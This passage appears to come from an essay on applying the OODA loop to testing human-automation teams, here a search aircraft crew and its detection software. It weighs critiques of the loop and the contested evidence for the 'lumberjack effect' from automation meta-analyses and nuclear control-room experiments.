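| Both | 60 | 80 |
| Operator only | 20 | 0 |
| Software only | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 |
| Total found | 100 | 80 |

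Improving the software's score would do little for this team if the extra swimmers it found were ones the operator already spots.

Wojton and colleagues go further, saying that testers cannot predict a team's performance from what they know about its individual members. They propose also measuring the interaction, including whether the person and machine have compatible pictures of the world, whether their roles are clear, how they divide their attention, and how work passes between them. Testers can obtain these measures only while the person and machine are working together, so separate sessions with the operator and the software won't provide them.

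Their work is a framework of definitions, and these measures have not yet been shown to predict mission results better than stage scores do. Testers can use both, though. They could fill in a table like the one above for observing, and another for orienting that shows how often the operator and the software misjudge the same situation.

### Repairs and rivals

Blaha keeps Boyd's diagram but gives the machine its own version, in which chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and algorithms and stored knowledge replace previous experience. Blaha also suggests adding models of the operator so that the machine can predict what the operator will do or need.

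The two loops can then run concurrently and exchange occasional messages, or each can take the other's output as its input. When they are linked this tightly, the joint work stops if the person leaves, unless the machine can carry on alone. Blaha gives the example of a shift change, when the machine may keep running but miss changes it could learn about only from a person.

A tester could stage this with the search aircraft. While one operator hands over to another, the coordination centre reports by radio that a patrol boat has already covered the next sector. The test would show whether the new operator hears about the report and whether anyone passes it to the aircraft. A test designed only to detect an inattentive human would miss cases where the machine is out of the loop. Blaha offers the model as a way to think about design, not as a tested method of measurement.

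In *Rethinking OODA*, Bryant (2006) argues that the loop no longer fits modern theories of cognition and proposes replacing it with a cycle called Critique–Explore–Compare–Adapt. The cycle starts with a person's mental model of the plan, which they compare with what is happening and revise if necessary. Using this cycle would lead testers to measure how long an operator keeps following a plan that no longer fits, which the simple loop makes easy to overlook. For example, testers could report wreckage far south of the planned search area and time how long the operator takes to question the plan.

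To work out how to redesign the loop, Grant and Kooter compared it with other models of command and with the needs of network-centric warfare, in which forces share information over a network. Blaha concludes from reviews like theirs that the models have more similarities than differences. Replacing the loop would therefore give testers some new things to measure, but they would still struggle to find where one mental step ends and the next begins.

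### Does it matter which stage the machine takes over?

The loop would be more useful if testers could predict an operator's problems from the stages that a machine performs. The main evidence that they can do so is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. It used Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages, which closely match Boyd's, and treated a system as more automated if it took over a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

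For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means that the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
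| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was stronger in the six experiments where automation extended from analysing information to choosing actions, roughly the step from orient to decide. There, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1.00, and both involved people who also wrote the meta-analysis. The method also treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, so a correlation of −1.00 shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

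Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the effect applies to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found an effect. But one had only three people per condition and another had six in total, so they could easily have missed an effect.

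Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation describe real systems well. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration describing several airlines that defined fixed levels for their pilots and later abandoned them. Pilots switch on autopilots, automatic throttles and other features in many combinations, which can't all be ranked on a single scale.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested a pressure-relief system by following procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated help, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Their awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. Automation had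 no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve had failed but the procedure software had not. Software that helps a crew manage a stuck valve may well help more when it does more of the work. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice. They had four other criticisms:

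- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various readings were. A crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.

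The small sample is a serious problem. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so each crew could be surprised only once. If the researchers balanced the order of the conditions, only two crews met their first failure in each condition.

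In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have since argued that researchers should also study failures in the sensors and equipment that automation depends on, such as the false sensor readings on the Boeing 737 MAX. These failures and failures of the automation itself can both occur in service, so a test team should stage both.

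The dispute is unresolved, although some researchers write as if it were settled. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs", but Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's relevance to complex work an open question. The nuclear experiment was too small, and the earlier experiments included too few professionals, to show whether the effect occurs in professionals.

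### Where the loop helps and where it misleads

The loop is a good checklist for planning a test and tracing a failure, even if it doesn't match how people think. A team can use it to check that they record when an alert reached the screen, what the operator understood and when her command arrived.

The loop misleads testers when they treat its four stages as separate mental steps with their own durations. A requirement that operators "decide within three seconds" would be impossible to check for someone who recognizes a situation and acts without a separate decision step, and it could push others to rush. Testers could instead require an aircraft to be clear of a helicopter's path five seconds before the helicopter arrives, which they can measure regardless of how the operator decides.

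Nor can a team work out how operators will cope with a failure just by identifying the stages that the machine performs.
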